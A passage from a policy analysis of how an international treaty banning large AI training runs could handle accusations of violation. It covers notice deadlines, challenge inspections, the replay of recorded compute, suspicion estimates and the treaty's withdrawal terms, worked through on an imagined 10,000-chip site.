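These steps have no deadlines, so a state could delay each one until the records had disappeared. Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for the accused state, which must acknowledge a notice of concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The state raising the concern sends the notice to the accused state, the head of the coalition's technical body and the Executive Council.

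If that doesn't settle the matter, the concerned state may ask the Executive Council for help, including a challenge inspection. The Council may hold closed technical sessions or have the technical body collect more documents. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend sabotage or military action.

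Scher and colleagues chose five days instead of the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten because AI moves quickly, and they think even five may be too long. They hope a fast procedure will persuade other states to wait for a ruling before using force. But the article sets no deadline for the ruling, and it doesn't specify what happens if the accused state stays silent, answers vaguely or cooperates fully without resolving the doubt.

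Very short deadlines can also hurt an innocent state. The owner of the imagined site would have five days to account for 14.4 million chip-hours, some of them classified. If it made a mistake, its rival could later call the mistake a lie. The owner should have to give only a basic account by the fifth day, and should have the right to correct errors that it reports itself.

### How the imagined case could end

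Suppose the rival makes an accusation about the 10,000-chip site under an agreement that combines these deadlines with the five steps. The accused state secures its surviving records at once and acknowledges the notice within 36 hours. By the fifth day, it states which chips served customers, which ran simulations, and when.

The dispute may end there if the electricity readings, job logs, invoices and interviews all independently support the accused state's account, because the rival's suspicion would then fall from 30% to about 3%. By the earlier figures, even another replay is justified only when suspicion is at least 5%, so a reasonable rival would drop the charge. A rival that considers a missed violation more harmful than those figures assume could still ask for the next step.

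That step is a focused investigation in which the verifier opens 228 intervals of recorded traffic and replays the work, which takes about 14 hours, while a few dozen chip-hours of simulations are examined in the sealed room. If every check succeeds and the compute accounting leaves too little unexplained work for a banned run, the verifier reports that it found no indication of one. That answers the charge about this site, but not any new charge that the state has a secret one.

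If one of the 228 checks fails, the estimated probability of a violation is about 10%, which justifies more checks but not punishment. If the owner then finds a backup that matches the hash and a second sample turns up no further failures, the verifier records a technical error, and the state loses some time and replaces a disk.

Three failures raise the suspicion to 98%, but the verifier should still look for a common cause before it reports cheating. Even if faults are independent, about one innocent state in 600 would fail three or more checks. Malice is by far the best explanation if the owner can't find intact copies, the replays fail on every machine, and all the failures involve the same group of chips. The Council can then order the state to give up chips or call for sanctions.

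The state might instead refuse to let the sealed room examine its simulations. If it offers to let inspectors measure the chips' power supply and passes that check, the suspicion may fall to 17%, assuming the measurement has become as reliable as the earlier test. That is too low to justify sanctions and, on the earlier figures, just too low to justify a two-month shutdown. If the state refuses every alternative, the other parties can penalise it for failing to cooperate and require it to switch off the chips. On those figures, an 89% suspicion would also justify sanctions for the run itself, but not a military strike.

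A state that won't accept any of this could leave the agreement. Under the draft, it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Other states could still attack it afterwards if they had credible evidence of a banned programme. An innocent state would usually lose more by leaving than by accepting a check, so withdrawing just after an accusation would look very suspicious.

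An innocent state is in the hardest position when it cooperates fully but the evidence no longer exists. This could happen if the accusation concerns a period before anyone installed taps and the operator had already deleted its logs. Cankaya wants the procedure to end in a finding of error or malice, but in this case the investigators could only guess. It would be more honest to allow a third finding, that the evidence doesn't settle the charge.

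If the accuser has the burden of persuasion, this verdict means the Council finds no violation. The suspicion remains at 30%, which on the earlier figures is enough for a temporary shutdown but not for sanctions. The state could keep its chips off until inspectors had fitted taps, then restart them under monitoring. The monitoring would give it better evidence against any later accusation, but its rival could still believe the banned run took place.
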